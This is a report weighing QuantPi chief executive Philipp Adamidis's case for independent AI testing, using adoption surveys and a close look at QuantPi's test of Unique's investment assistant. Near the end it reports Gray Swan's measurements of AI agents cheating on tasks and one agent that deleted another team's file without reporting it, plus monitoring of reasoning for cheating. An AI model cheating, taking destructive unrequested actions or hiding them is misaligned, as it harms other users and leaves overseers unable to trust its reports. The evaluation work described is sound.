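# Philipp Adamidis's case for independent third-party testing and assurance of AI systems

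## What Adamidis argues, in interviews and articles

Philipp Adamidis is the co-founder and chief executive of QuantPi, a company in Saarbrücken, Germany, that sells software for testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems. He started it in 2020 with Antoine Gautier and Artur Suleymanov as a spin-off from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research centre. Theobald (2022), in *CISPA start-up QuantPi explains how machines think*, traces the technology to Gautier's dissertation, which developed a mathematical theory for modelling complex networks. Adamidis's author page on the technology site Built In, *Philipp Adamidis*, lists a master's degree in business from Saarland University and an earlier start-up, Laneflare.

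Since 2022 Adamidis has argued that companies cannot make full use of AI until they can trust it, and that thorough testing gives them grounds for trust. The related idea that someone outside the company should run or check the tests is more evident in what QuantPi does than in anything he has said.

Adamidis has a financial stake in this argument because QuantPi sells the tests. Private investors led by the Berlin firm Capnamic put 2.5 million euros into the company in October 2022, as Müller (2022) reported in *Successful funding round for QuantPi*. The European Innovation Council, an EU body that funds young technology companies, added a grant of the same size in February 2024. Only 7 percent of the 648 complete applications succeeded, Müller (2024) noted in *EU investment boosts QuantPi's mission for trustworthy AI technology*. In its own project summary, published as *First risk management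 platform for generative AI testing* in the European Commission's research database CORDIS, QuantPi valued the market for AI risk management and governance at 220 million euros, growing 42.1 percent a year until 2029. Adamidis's stake doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does make his word alone weak evidence for claims about how badly companies need testing.

### The basic concepts

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether people can trust an AI system for a stated use. Used-car buyers face a similar question. Suppose a family wants a car for long motorway trips, and the dealer tells them the brakes are sound. Without an outside check, the family has only the dealer's self-declaration. An inspection station with no ties to the dealer or the family could examine the car and write a report, which would be a third-party assessment.

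The inspector might brake hard from several speeds on a wet road and measure the stopping distances, without lifting the bonnet. This is black-box testing, which judges a system only by the outputs it gives to chosen inputs. The test works just as well on a diesel car as on an electric one because it needs only speeds and stopping distances. In AI, a test that applies to any model, whatever its internal design, is called model-agnostic.

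The wet-road test doesn't require an outsider, though, since the dealer could run it on the same road with the same tape measure. How a test works is a separate question from who runs it, and Adamidis has said a great deal about how tests work but very little about who runs them.

Under EU law, providers of high-risk AI systems must complete a formal procedure called conformity assessment before they put a system on the market or into service, as VDE's *Conformity assessment of high‑risk AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains.

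### From explaining models to testing them

Adamidis's earliest statement, from January 2022, is about the opacity of AI. "You often just don't know exactly what AI has learned," he told Theobald, who was writing for CISPA's website. Adamidis saw "far more opportunities to use AI" than companies were taking, and blamed a lack of transparency that can become "a legal and economic risk for companies". Theobald concluded that many companies therefore fail to turn AI prototypes into products, which follows closely from Adamidis's remarks but is not a quotation from him. Neither gave a figure or named a company that had shelved a prototype for this reason.

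QuantPi's team tells a similar story about the company's beginnings in CORDIS's *Innovating responsibly in an AI-driven era*, an undated article on the EU-funded project. They recall that customers were slow to accept an AI system because they did not trust the black box. The recollection is probably sincere, but it is a vendor's account of its own market and comes from the same people who make the general claim.

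If the problem is that nobody understands the model, the natural remedy is to explain it, and QuantPi sold software for that at the time. The software, AutoXAI (XAI stands for "explainable AI"), showed which data and criteria had gone into a model's decision, whichever learning algorithm the customer used. An undated profile, Creative Destruction Lab's *QuantPi*, also describes the company's core technology, PiCrystal, as a way to explain models. PiCrystal broke existing explanation methods into building blocks and recombined them to suit a particular task.

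When QuantPi announced its first funding round in October 2022, Adamidis spoke of repeated incidents in which AI had done damage, including chatbots that wrote racist tweets and autopilots that caused accidents, as paraphrased by Gerhardt (2022) in *QuantPi raises 2.5 million euros*. He told the news site EU-Startups that intelligent systems can benefit humanity, but that a good coexistence with them needs "certain people and technologies". He did not say which people, and the phrase could include outside auditors or just as easily a company's own risk staff.

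The chatbot example fits poorly with the January argument. People could see that the chatbot's tweets were racist without looking inside it. A company worried about that kind of failure wants to know how the system will respond to strangers, and an account of its inner workings is at best an indirect way to find out.

QuantPi's product moved in the same direction. By May 2025, AI Verify Foundation's *Unique x QuantPi* (2025), a case study from a Singapore testing programme, described PiCrystal as an engine that assesses any black box through its inputs and outputs. One likely reason is that companies increasingly use models they did not build. Unique, the financial software firm whose assistant QuantPi tested in that programme, trains no models of its own and uses ready-made ones from suppliers such as Microsoft and Google. Testers of such a system can often do little more than send it questions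 and study the answers. In its entry in the OECD's tool catalogue, *QuantPi Platform for AI Risk Management*, which the OECD has not vetted, QuantPi advertises the same measurements for every model, whether a company built or bought it.

Adamidis does not discuss a drawback of moving from explaining AI systems to testing them. Testing can show that a bank's lending model turns down equally qualified applicants from two districts at different rates, but testing alone cannot explain why the bank rejected a particular applicant. So if part of the legal risk he described in 2022 comes from being unable to explain a decision, testing behaviour does not reduce that part. QuantPi still lists explainability among the things it assesses, now alongside bias, robustness and performance.

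When the European grant was announced in February 2024, Adamidis added speed to his case, saying the money would help to ensure the safe and responsible use of AI "without slowing down progress". Müller's report also mentions a new kind of customer, companies that could use QuantPi's platform to check generative AI tools (systems that produce text, images and the like) before buying them. QuantPi's account of the first year of work, in CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, is more open about the commercial aims. It presents safety as a way for companies to move quickly, listing faster deployment and a positive return on AI spending as objectives, followed by protection from reputational damage and legal risk.

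### The 2025 article

Adamidis's longest statement is a March 2025 article for Built In, *Why You Need Collaborative AI Governance to Accelerate Adoption*. He begins by observing that most companies fail to get AI beyond the trial stage, citing figures from the consultancies BCG and Everest Group. He attributes this to departments working in isolation. Technical teams care about how well the model performs, compliance teams about the rules, and business leaders about the return. Each aim is reasonable, but when the groups cannot see one another's aims, the result is friction and less trust.

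Adamidis writes that for AI to become part of a company's core operations, "it must be trusted by all stakeholders". He argues that technical accuracy and good results in a controlled environment are not enough for this. The company also has to know how the model behaves across varied situations, how it handles rare and awkward cases, and whether it has unintended biases.

The next step in the article is to translate test results for different readers. A compliance officer needs detailed audit documentation, while a business leader wants clear measures of the effect on revenue and customers. Management needs an overview of every AI system in use or in development, and the technical team needs the full test results. Companies have traditionally handled this through what Adamidis calls "endless meetings", with reports written by hand and no standard measures. He proposes software that runs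 the same tests on every project and turns the results into a suitable report for each reader. He also recommends a quality council with members from different departments, a chief AI officer to oversee the work, and training for employees.

This argument differs somewhat from his 2022 one, in which the obstacle was external risk from the law and the market. In the Built In article, the obstacle is largely a failure of coordination, and testing speeds up adoption by giving people who have to agree with one another the same set of facts. That is plausible, and it would hold even if the tests found nothing alarming. But it also makes distrust only part of the problem. Adamidis attributes a significant share of companies' difficulties to people and processes, and a company could have those difficulties even with a system that everybody trusted.

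The article's text never mentions QuantPi, but it recommends the kind of testing and governance tools that QuantPi sells. It does not call for outside assessors. The stakeholders it describes are all in-house, and its closest reference to an outsider is the compliance officer's audit documentation.

Six days before Adamidis's article appeared, Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, urged the EU to require third-party assessments of general-purpose AI models, the large models on which other companies build their products. They wanted an exemption only where a provider had searched for four weeks and found no qualified assessor. They pointed to the conflict of interest in letting providers assess themselves, and also made an argument close to Adamidis's own theme. A carmaker can demand certificates from its suppliers, but a small firm building on a large technology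 company's model has to accept the model as offered or go without it, and independent test results would give that firm something to rely on. Adamidis could have used this argument, but his article is about companies adopting AI, not the makers of the largest models, and covers only what a company can do for itself.

### Where outside assessors come in

The closest Adamidis comes to the subject is a quotation from March 2024. QuantPi had agreed to offer the services of BABL AI, a firm that audits algorithms, through its own platform. In the announcement, *BABL AI and QuantPi Announce Partnership*, Werner (2024) quotes Adamidis as saying that QuantPi brings technical expertise and that BABL AI adds "in-depth industry knowledge into auditing and certifying AI systems". Adamidis praises BABL AI's knowledge, but the word "independent" appears only in Werner's text. He is not quoted as arguing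 that companies should not assess their own work, although the announcement was a good opportunity to do so.

Adamidis does not say in any interview, article or talk found for this report that self-declared compliance is inadequate, that independent assessors should be compulsory, or how the EU AI Act should divide the work between companies and outside bodies. This part of the case therefore relies on what QuantPi has done and what other people at the company have said.

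In the Singapore programme, QuantPi was the outside tester of Unique's assistant for investment research. It also took part in a trial, involving the AI assurance laboratory TÜV AI.Lab, that assessed a system for recommending job candidates on the recruiting platform Stepstone. CORDIS's *AI risk tests expose hidden flaws in generative AI* describes that trial and quotes Lukas Bieringer, QuantPi's head of policy and grants. In his view, companies know the rules but cannot produce technical evidence that "holds up in front of a notified body or auditor". (A notified body is an outside organisation that EU law designates to carry out conformity assessments.) Bieringer assumes that an outsider will examine the evidence, and does not argue for outside review where the law leaves that examination to the company.

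HPE's *QuantPi*, a sponsor profile, presents QuantPi's software as a base for certifiers, who can offer their services "on top of the QuantPi Platform". QuantPi supplies the measurements, whether or not an auditor later uses them. Companies can also use the software only to check themselves, and the OECD catalogue entry advertises a ready-made set of EU AI Act rules for customers to use. QuantPi can sell to both certifiers and companies that test their own systems, which may be one reason its chief executive has never had to choose between them in public.

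### The argument in three steps

Taken together, Adamidis's statements and QuantPi's practice support the following argument.

1. **Distrust blocks adoption.** Companies leave useful AI systems on the shelf because they cannot tell how the systems will behave or what legal and financial trouble they might bring. Adamidis has said this in one form or another since January 2022. It is a claim about cause, so it needs evidence that companies would go ahead if they trusted the systems more, and that cost, poor data or a weak business case is not what really stops them.

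2. **Systematic testing, on any model, can supply the missing evidence.** Adamidis argues for broad testing in the Built In article, and the claim that one method fits every model comes mainly from QuantPi as a company. Everything here depends on whether the chosen inputs resemble what the system will meet in use. Even then a test yields a measurement and not a verdict: as CORDIS points out, people still have to decide how much risk they will accept.

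3. **The evidence is more credible when an outsider produces or checks it.** Adamidis has not said this directly. It is the natural reading of QuantPi's work with BABL AI, TÜV AI.Lab and Unique, and it depends on outsiders being competent and well informed as well as independent. It could also fail while the rest of the argument stands, because a company might learn everything it needs from tests that its own staff ran.

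## Surveys and interviews on whether distrust holds back AI adoption

In his Built In article, Adamidis cites two figures to show that companies struggle to adopt AI, though neither measures distrust. Only 26 percent of companies have the capabilities to move beyond proofs of concept (small trials to show that an idea can work), and about 90 percent of generative AI projects did not reach production, meaning regular use in the business.

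### Where the two figures come from

The 26 percent comes from a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) survey, *Where's the Value in AI?* (De Bellefonds, Charanya and colleagues, 2024), which asked 1,000 senior executives in 59 countries to rate their own companies on 30 capabilities, such as change management and cybersecurity. BCG weighted the ratings by how much each capability contributed to the value that respondents reported getting from AI, and combined them into a score out of 100. The 26 percent are the companies that scored above 50. The figure therefore reflects how companies rated themselves, not how many of their projects succeeded.

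BCG attributes about 70 percent of companies' difficulties to people and processes, 20 percent to technology and 10 percent to algorithms. That split rests partly on the consultants' experience, and BCG earns money by advising companies on people and processes. The survey answers are more evenly spread. Two-thirds of the executives had trouble establishing the return on AI projects, but 48 percent cited a lack of accurate or reliable models and 46 percent difficulty ensuring security and compliance. The last two complaints come closest to what Adamidis describes. De Bellefonds and colleagues add that security, compliance and responsible use worry the advanced companies more, while the others are still working on the basics. Doubts about AI may therefore matter most to companies that already know how to use it.

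The 90 percent figure is harder to trace. Adamidis credits a report by the research firm Everest Group, but the number seems to come from a Forbes column by the firm's chief executive, Peter Bendor-Samuel. According to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Making Generative AI workable*, he wrote that around 90 percent of generative AI pilots were unlikely to reach production in the near term. If that is the source, Adamidis has presented a forecast about pilots as a count of failures. Everest Group's blog post *How To Achieve the Promise of Generative AI* puts the failure rate at "somewhere between 70 and 90%" and credits the firm's research, but gives no sample or method.

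For a survey from the same period, Everest Group (2024) and the consultancy Yates interviewed more than 50 chief information officers, starting in October 2023. They found that 61 percent of companies were exploring or piloting generative AI and 22 percent were already using it in at least one process. When the officers named their top three challenges in scaling it up, 73 percent chose unclear measures of success, 68 percent cost and 64 percent the speed at which the technology was changing. Data security and privacy followed at 55 percent, and a shortage of talent at 41 percent. None of these five challenges is about unreliable output. The 22 percent figure is compatible with the 90 percent failure rate, because a company that runs ten pilots and keeps one has that failure rate and also counts as a user.

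Even a reliable failure rate would not show that distrust caused the failures. Suppose an insurer tries an AI assistant for its claims staff and drops it after three months. The legal department may have refused to approve it because nobody knew how often it invented policy terms, or the assistant may have worked well but cost more than it saved. Either would count as a failed project. Good testing could even raise the number of failures by exposing bad systems before launch.

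The same problem affects newer figures. S&P Global (2025) found that the share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production had risen from 17 to 42 percent. Gartner's *Why 50% of GenAI Projects Fail* does list causes for generative AI projects being abandoned after a proof of concept: poor data, inadequate risk controls, rising costs and unclear business value. Only the risk controls fit Adamidis's explanation well, and Gartner does not say how many projects each cause accounts for. In a later survey of 152 chief executives at large companies, BCG again identified execution as the main problem. More than half of the executives named the need to connect AI projects to profit and loss as a key barrier. The first step of the wider argument depends on distrust being the main cause, although Adamidis's article, in which he also blames people and processes, does not.

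### The reasons firms give

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that have considered AI but do not use it to give their reasons. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, an analysis by the AI Council, an advisory body to the Bulgarian Chamber of Commerce and Industry (BCCI), reports the 2025 results. Firms could give more than one reason, and 70.3 percent cited a lack of expertise, 53.6 percent unclear legal consequences, and 52.7 percent worries about data protection and privacy. Only 17.8 percent said AI would not be useful to them.

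Firms that had considered AI but did not use it make up 11.1 percent of EU businesses with ten or more staff. About 20 percent already used AI, and the survey does not cover why the remaining firms, roughly 69 percent, neither used it nor had considered it. The survey also leaves out the financial sector, where a faulty model can be especially costly.

Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, gives a longer list of reasons from the same survey. Her percentages look much lower because she calculates them as a share of all firms in each size group, including those that use AI or never considered it.

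| Reason for not using AI | Firms with 50–249 staff | Firms with 250 or more staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of expertise | 10.5% | 10.3% |
| Data protection and privacy | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| Unclear legal consequences | 7.5% | 8.1% |
| Missing or poor data | 6.5% | 6.9% |
| Incompatible systems | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Cost | 5.7% | 5.5% |
| Ethical concerns | 3.5% | 3.4% |
| AI not useful | 2.1% | 1.6% |

Legal and privacy worries rank above cost in both columns, and large firms cite privacy almost as often as lack of expertise. This is the best statistical support for Adamidis, whose 2022 version of the argument stressed legal and economic risk. But testing would relieve only some of these worries. Tests of a model's answers won't reassure a firm that worries about where its customer records go once an outside supplier has them. A firm that doesn't understand the law may need legal advice before it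 needs testing. More than half of the firms in Eurostat's group said the legal consequences were unclear, although QuantPi's Lukas Bieringer has said that companies know the rules and lack the evidence.

None of the eight reasons is doubt about whether the system will work reliably, the concern that testing addresses most directly. "Lack of expertise" may include some of this doubt. A firm with nobody able to judge a supplier's claims could reasonably call its problem a skills shortage, and an outside tester could fill part of that gap.

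In other surveys from 2026, the main obstacles were a lack of skills, cost or a lack of need. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a study of euro-area firms in which the most common obstacle for those using little or no AI was a lack of skills, followed by concerns about privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) names high costs and skill shortages as the obstacles to wider use among small and medium-sized firms. In the United States, the Census Bureau asked businesses why they did not plan to adopt AI. NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* reports that the most common answer in that state was that AI did not apply to their business, and the second was that they did not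 know enough about what it could do. Independent testing would not persuade a company that sees no use for AI to adopt it.

### Adoption has risen anyway

The share of EU firms using AI rose from 13.5 percent in 2024 to about 20 percent in 2025, although Eurostat widened its definition of AI between those years. Finland's share reached 55 percent in spring 2026, up 17 percentage points in a year, according to Statistics Finland's *Of enterprises 55 per cent used artificial intelligence technologies in 2026* (2026). In Markeviciute's figures, Finnish firms were among the most likely in Europe to cite a lack of expertise as a barrier. This is probably because more of them had tried to work out how to use AI, so a commonly cited barrier can be a sign of interest.

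Estimates for the United States in spring 2026 are lower. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of businesses using AI at about 18 percent in April, and a paper from the Bureau of Economic Analysis puts it at just over 21 percent for the second quarter. TechInformed reports that the Bureau's paper also checked businesses' forecasts of their own AI use against the outcome half a year on. Forecasts from the third quarter of 2023 implied that the proportion of AI users would rise by more than a quarter, but the actual rise was 14 percent. In late 2025, just over 20 percent expected to be using AI within six months, and slightly more than that did. Businesses in general now seem to carry out their plans to use AI.

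This growth came without widespread outside assurance, which Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* describes as still underused. So a typical company can start using AI without an outside assessor, but that doesn't show whether it will trust AI with important work. In the European survey that The Brussels Times covered, 42 percent of firms used AI or related management software, and most of those users called their use limited and experimental. In the United States, Bonney and colleagues found that 57 percent of adopters used AI in three or fewer business functions. Distrust could explain this limited use, but so could a shortage of skilled staff or worthwhile tasks.

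### What deployers and a vendor say

The strongest statement in favour of Adamidis's claim comes from an interview for *The Missing Layer*. Fathom, a group that campaigns for shared AI assurance standards, spoke to people who deploy, fund or evaluate AI. Dave Garland, managing partner of the venture arm of the National Association of Realtors, told the group that the biggest barrier to AI adoption in older industries is the absence of assurance, and described companies as "completely paralyzed by the level of uncertainty that comes with it". As an investor, Garland has reason to want AI suppliers to carry more of the risk, and he was describing other people's companies.

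Both deployers Fathom quotes already use AI and find outside checks useful in some cases, but neither is quoted as saying that his organisation shelved a system for lack of one. Girish Nadkarni, chief AI officer at the Mount Sinai hospital system, checks clinical AI tools with measured error rates, human sign-off and a second AI system that grades their output. He told Fathom that hiring external auditors for every use would be "unworkable", though it becomes almost standard for high-risk decisions. Steve Abbott of Gusto, a payroll and personnel software company, said independent verification can help responsible companies innovate. Abbott runs government affairs, so he has an interest in how any verification rules turn out. Gusto uses AI to track changes in employment rules, and its own lawyers and policy experts check the results.

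Alexandru Voica, head of corporate affairs at Synthesia, gives a more concrete account from the seller's side. Synthesia sells software for making videos with AI-generated presenters. In *Audits, not essays*, Voica recalls that big customers used to question the company's lawyers and security staff for months before buying. In 2024 Synthesia obtained certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, and he credits it with "a significant speed up of procurement cycles". He gives no figures, and a company with a new certificate has an incentive to advertise it. His account is still plausible, because an accepted certificate can replace many questions that each customer would otherwise ask separately.

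However, ISO/IEC 42001 certifies a management system. Auditors check whether a company has sound procedures for assessing risks, looking after data and overseeing AI systems throughout their life, but they do not test how the product behaves. So if Voica is right, an outsider's approval can speed up sales without any product test, which supports the third step of the argument more than the second. His customers were also buying before the certificate existed, though more slowly.

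### Why demand for assurance is weak

If distrust were the main thing keeping companies from valuable AI projects, they should be willing to pay to remove it. A bank that expects an AI system to save it ten million euros a year, and hesitates only because it can't tell whether the system is safe, would spend a hundred thousand to find out. Yet Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that promotes assurance, finds less demand for independent assurance than its value warrants. It names regulation, liability and market expectations as the main sources of demand. Its judgement that demand is weak deserves some weight because an advocate of assurance would presumably prefer to report strong demand.

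The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology reached a similar view in *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). It estimated that possible spending on AI assurance in the UK exceeded the market's turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion, and blamed the gap partly on poor understanding of AI's risks and of what assurance does. In a survey of 1,347 business leaders, only 44 percent agreed that they felt comfortable demonstrating that the AI systems their organisations develop or deploy comply with existing rules. This points to a lack of confidence, but it had not stopped the organisations from building or using AI, since the question was about systems they already had.

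Weak demand for outside assurance doesn't rule out distrust, since a worried company can test its systems itself, as Mount Sinai does. Advocates can also argue, more persuasively, that buyers can't yet tell good assurance from bad. Garland told Fathom that when a vendor claims independent validation, he asks "validated by whom, and under whose financial leverage?" If any garage could print an inspection certificate, car buyers who worried about the brakes would still pay nothing extra for one, and honest dealers would stop paying for real inspections.

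Fathom adds that companies get little credit for buying assurance. Regulators, insurers and customers have no agreed way to recognise it, and insurers lack the data to offer lower premiums. A company could therefore pay for an excellent assessment and still face the same legal exposure and questions from customers.

This reply is reasonable, but it makes the original claim hard to test, because strong demand for assurance would count as evidence that companies distrust AI, and weak demand as evidence that they distrust the assurance too. The surveys and interviews don't settle which explanation is right.

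An experiment could test whether distrust holds back AI adoption. A government or an insurer could pay for assessments of several hundred stalled AI projects, using assessors whose reports insurers and large customers had agreed to accept. Half of the companies, chosen at random, would get their results immediately and the rest six months later. If distrust was the obstacle, the first group should launch many more of the systems that passed. If the projects had stalled over staff, cost or a weak business case, launch rates in the two groups should be about the same. Giving some companies a private report that no insurer or customer had promised to accept would also show whether they needed the information itself or its acceptance by insurers and customers.

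Evidence that is easier to collect probably already exists. Vendors such as Synthesia know how long each sale took before and after certification, and could compare those times with uncertified competitors' over the same period. Companies that cancel AI projects could record why at the time, distinguishing between unreliable results, legal doubts, cost and lack of use.

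## How QuantPi tests an AI system, and what one published test showed

A company that holds back from AI out of distrust needs test results precise enough to act on. The fullest public example of QuantPi's work is its 2025 test of Unique's Investment Research Assistant. The test took 76 hours, but no scores from it were published.

### How PiCrystal builds a test

QuantPi's testing engine, PiCrystal, combines three kinds of function, according to AI Verify Foundation's case study of the test. *Embedders* extract a property from each test item, such as the length of a question, and sort the items by it. *Perturbers* alter the inputs, for example by adding typos. *Metrics* score the system's performance, robustness or fairness.

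Suppose a bank adviser asks an assistant, "Which of our funds hold shares in Siemens?" One embedder labels the question as short, and another labels it as a question about fund holdings. A perturber adds typos to produce a second version, "Wich of our funds hold shares in Seimens?" PiCrystal sends both versions to the assistant, and a metric scores each reply against the correct answer. After many questions, the tester can compare the average scores on short questions about holdings with and without typos.

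Each combination of a group, an alteration and a metric is a scenario. Three question lengths, four subjects and two spellings make 24 groups, and scoring each group on three metrics gives 72 scores. The software can use one reply for several scores, so it doesn't have to repeat the question for each. Reuse of this kind probably explains QuantPi's claim, in CORDIS's *First automated risk management platform to enable safety, fairness, explainability*, that PiCrystal delivers results more than five times faster than assessing each risk individually. QuantPi gives no timings to support the figure.

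The perturbers target a weakness that QuantPi often finds. Lukas Bieringer told CORDIS that the first problem to appear is typically unstable behaviour, where the same kind of request gets materially different replies depending on its phrasing, language or context.

Testers can rerun a finished set of scenarios on any other system with the same input and output format. This is useful because a new model version or a reworded prompt can make old results obsolete. But embedders and perturbers are specific to a use case, so "any model" means any model that does the same job. Adding typos, for example, is no use for testing software that reads X-rays. Scores for an investment assistant and an X-ray reader also wouldn't be comparable.

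### The test of Unique's assistant

The test was part of the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025 and paired 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, organised the pilot and set out its rules in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The application had to be live or about to go live, and an outside firm had to test the application itself, not just the language model inside it or the company's procedures. Unique already had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its procedures.

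Relationship managers at banks use Unique's assistant to search for stocks in ordinary language, extract reasons for an investment from fact sheets, and draft emails to clients. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and a language model uses them to write an answer.

QuantPi and Unique agreed on two use cases. In the first, QuantPi tested the answers of the whole assistant. In the second, Document Search, QuantPi tested only the search component, which returned the ten passages it ranked most relevant to each question.

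Unique supplied about 100 samples, and QuantPi altered them to make 100 more. The case study describes Unique's data as anonymised but real, yet elsewhere calls the test dataset "synthetically generated" and possibly of poor quality. That description may refer only to the altered samples. If it also covers the originals, the test is weaker evidence of how the assistant handles advisers' real questions.

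Unique's technical team spent 12 hours preparing data and connecting the systems, and its subject experts spent 4 hours reviewing results and writing reference answers. QuantPi spent 60 hours on setup, testing and analysis. The direct cost of running the model was $3.60. Even if PiCrystal's efficiency had cut that bill by 80 percent, it would have saved less than $15. Nearly all the cost was people's time, and the hardest task was finding test data. Speed matters more when a company reruns large tests every week.

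### What the metrics measure

QuantPi used two main metrics for the whole assistant. *Cosine similarity* compares the meaning of the assistant's answer with that of the reference answer. Software turns each text into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculates the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, A and B:

cosine similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. QuantPi measured the share of answers that passed a threshold of 0.4 and the share that passed 0.8. A high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. "The fund returned 8 percent last year" and "The fund returned 3 percent last year" differ only in the number the adviser needs, so they would probably score as very similar.

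*Faithfulness* measures how closely an answer keeps to the passages the search component found. A language model breaks the answer and the passages into separate claims, then checks how many of the answer's claims appear in the passages. If an answer makes five claims and the passages support four, its faithfulness is 0.8.

A completely faithful answer can still be wrong. Suppose an adviser asks what a fund charged in 2025, and the search component returns the 2023 fact sheet. The language model accurately reports the 2023 fee. The passages support every claim in the answer, so it scores 1.0 for faithfulness, and the adviser gives the client an outdated figure. A model can also ignore a bad passage and give the right fee from its training data, which lowers its faithfulness score. Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assurance*, point out that search and generation fail in different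 ways, and that a tester who sees only the final answer can't tell which one failed.

The Document Search tests dealt with part of this problem. One metric, *mean reciprocal rank*, measures how high the first relevant passage appears in the search results. The tester divides 1 by the rank of that passage for each question, then averages these values across all questions. If the first relevant passages for three questions are at ranks 1, 2 and 3, the score is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) / 3, or 0.61. *Lenient retrieval accuracy* records only whether a relevant passage appeared anywhere in the search results, so all three questions would get full marks.

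The third search metric, *word overlap rate*, is the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the best-matching passage. QuantPi and Unique concluded afterwards that it suited their data best, partly because it doesn't require an exact match. It also ignores word order, so the passage "fund B outperformed fund A" would score 100% against the reference answer "fund A outperformed fund B".

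### How much 200 samples can prove

QuantPi and Unique acknowledge that their sample was too small for statistically significant results. If the assistant answered 80 percent of the questions acceptably, the 95 percent margin of error would be about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the pass rate (here 0.8) and n is the number of independent questions.

| Independent questions | Margin of error at an 80% pass rate |
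|---|---|
| 20 | ±17.5 points |
| 100 | ±7.8 points |
| 200 | ±5.5 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

With 200 independent questions, the true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74.5 to 85.5 percent. For a subgroup of 20, such as long questions with typos, the range is 62.5 to 97.5 percent, so the assistant could be poor or excellent. PiCrystal's strength is dividing results into many scenarios, but each division leaves fewer questions in each group.

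The margin of 5.5 points is also too small, because altered copies are not independent samples. An assistant that can't find a fund's fee will probably fail on both the clean question and the misspelt one. In the extreme case, every copy passes or fails along with its original, so 200 samples measure the overall pass rate no more precisely than 100 do, and the margin is 7.8 points. The copies still work well for measuring the effect of typos, since the tester compares the same question in two spellings.

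Rare failures are harder to catch. If an assistant recommends a forbidden product once in every 200 questions on average, a test of 200 independent questions has about a 37 percent chance of missing the problem.

Reducing the margin to five points takes about 246 independent questions per subgroup, or 2,460 for ten separate subgroups. Unique's experts spent four hours on about 100 original samples. At that pace, 2,460 samples would take them nearly 100 hours, and faster testing software would save little of that time.

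### What the published results leave out

Nobody outside the project can tell how well the assistant did. The case study defines the metrics but gives no scores. *AI Verify Foundation*, Unique's own account of the pilot, gives none either. The section headed "The Results" in a Unique blog post covers the small sample and the difficulty of identifying risks, but gives no figures.

Unique says that the test showed where poor search results led to poor answers, and that it changed its search methods and prompts as a result. Such findings are useful to a developer, who can fix a fault without knowing exactly how often it occurs, but they are much less informative for a bank deciding whether to buy the assistant.

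Scores alone might not have helped the bank much either. QuantPi and Unique write that they could not judge whether a value such as 0.4 was good or bad without a comparable use case. They could have created a comparison by running the same scenarios with a different language model inside the assistant, which is what PiCrystal's reusable format is for. They left that for future work, along with testing how the assistant handles manipulation attempts and conversations of more than ten messages.

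Many of the risks they had listed also went untested. The tests covered accuracy, hallucination and robustness. The untested risks included the assistant recommending cryptocurrency to a client who is not allowed to trade it, giving worse advice to some demographic groups, or revealing too much client information, and advisers misusing it to generate advice that benefits themselves. Demographic bias is difficult to test partly because regulation prevents firms from collecting some of the necessary data, such as ethnicity. Misuse depends on what the adviser is trying to do, so isolated questions about stocks would be unlikely to reveal it.

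Limited time and resources, and a desire to protect intellectual property, also restricted QuantPi's access to the subsystems that influence the assistant's answers. Unique concluded that checking only the final output is insufficient. AI Verify Foundation reached the same conclusion from the pilot as a whole and said that checking intermediate steps is necessary for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. This applies to QuantPi's main selling point, that its tests need only inputs and outputs, because such tests are easy to run on any system but not always enough.

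LatticeFlow AI later examined the same assistant and saw more of its workings than QuantPi had. *Investment Insights Agent* (2026) assesses Unique's product against guidance from FINMA, the Swiss financial regulator. The assessors could chat with the assistant and open both the references behind each answer and the knowledge base it searched, using interfaces available to any customer. They could therefore compare individual claims with their sources and generate questions from the documents. They gave a "comply" verdict on all four risks they examined, but published no scores and left each bank to set its own pass marks. A bank could learn a fair amount from the two published tests about how outsiders had examined the assistant, but not how often it was wrong.

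### What testers gain by treating every model alike

Testing many systems on the same tasks allows the comparison missing from Unique's test. In December 2026 the AI safety firm Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. One of them measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Gray Swan ran 20 models through the same 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8 percent of runs, according to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*.

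Buyers would struggle to learn of such differences from the makers' descriptions. The two Google models' scores differ almost eightfold, so a company can't simply choose a trusted brand. The gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large for a small sample to explain, but smaller gaps mean less. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1 percent, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 7.8, which is too wide to rank it confidently against models with similar scores.

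Testers in a comparison like this still have to watch what an agent does along the way. Faisal describes an agent that Gray Swan asked to free up space in a shared store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Anyone who checked only for free space would have recorded a success. In the work behind its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also used an automated monitor to review each model's full sequence of reasoning and actions for cheating.

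A bank could use a general comparison like Gray Swan's to avoid a model that tends to cut corners, but not to find out whether Unique's assistant reports fund fees correctly. Most firms in the Singapore pilot used test data made for the particular application and seldom relied on ready-made benchmarks.

### What outputs cannot reveal

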